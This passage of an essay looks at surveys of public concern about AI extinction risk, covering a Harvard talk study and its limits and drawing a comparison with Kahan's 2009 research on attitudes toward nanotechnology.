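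The study shows that argument alone can raise concern, at least for an evening. It doesn't show how people who hadn't chosen to attend would respond. The organisers advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and a bookshop's mailing list. The audience's average estimate before the talk was three times the 16% that AI researchers had given in 2023, though the Harvard question added the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies. The comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 attendees, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. The study had no control group and no later follow-up.

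Arguments seem to have less effect on people who know the subject, as the answers of the few experts at Harvard suggested. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts articles on AI safety to read and found only a slight increase in concern, which could have been due to chance. If public warnings raised concern in 2023, they probably did so mainly among people who were hearing the arguments for the first time. That would also help explain why concern jumped once and then stayed level.

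### The lesson from nanotechnology

Researchers had a similar dispute in the 2000s about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls found that few Americans knew much about it, but those who did usually thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it. This "familiarity hypothesis" resembles the case for wide release, although supporters of release hope for better judgement as well as approval.

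Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested the hypothesis in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. They gave some Americans a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, and gave others none. They also measured everyone's cultural outlook. Egalitarians who stress the community's interests tend to take the dangers of industry and technology more seriously than individualists who accept social hierarchy.

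The two groups had similar views of nanotechnology without the information, but among people who read the same balanced text, individualists leaned more toward seeing benefits and egalitarians more toward seeing risks. Kahan and colleagues also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to be relaxed about technology in general. The apparent effect of knowledge in the polls was therefore a difference in who took an interest, and one could misinterpret the views of Annenberg's heavy users in the same way.

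The result transfers only partly to AI. Hardly anyone in 2009 had knowingly used nanotechnology, so participants had only a text and their own values to go on. A chatbot user can check a claim for herself. If someone tells her that chatbots never invent sources, she can ask for five and look them up, whatever she thinks of big business. So far, use also divides Americans more than party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly, a gap of 5 points, compared with 25 points between non-users and heavy users. (Party is only a rough guide to cultural outlook, though.)

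But nobody can check the risk of extinction by using a chatbot. Much like Kahan's participants, people have to rely on arguments and on whom they trust. His experiment suggests that people would broadly agree that chatbots make things up, but increasingly quarrel over whether AI could end humanity. Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on extinction since 2023, although the change of government may explain that just as well.
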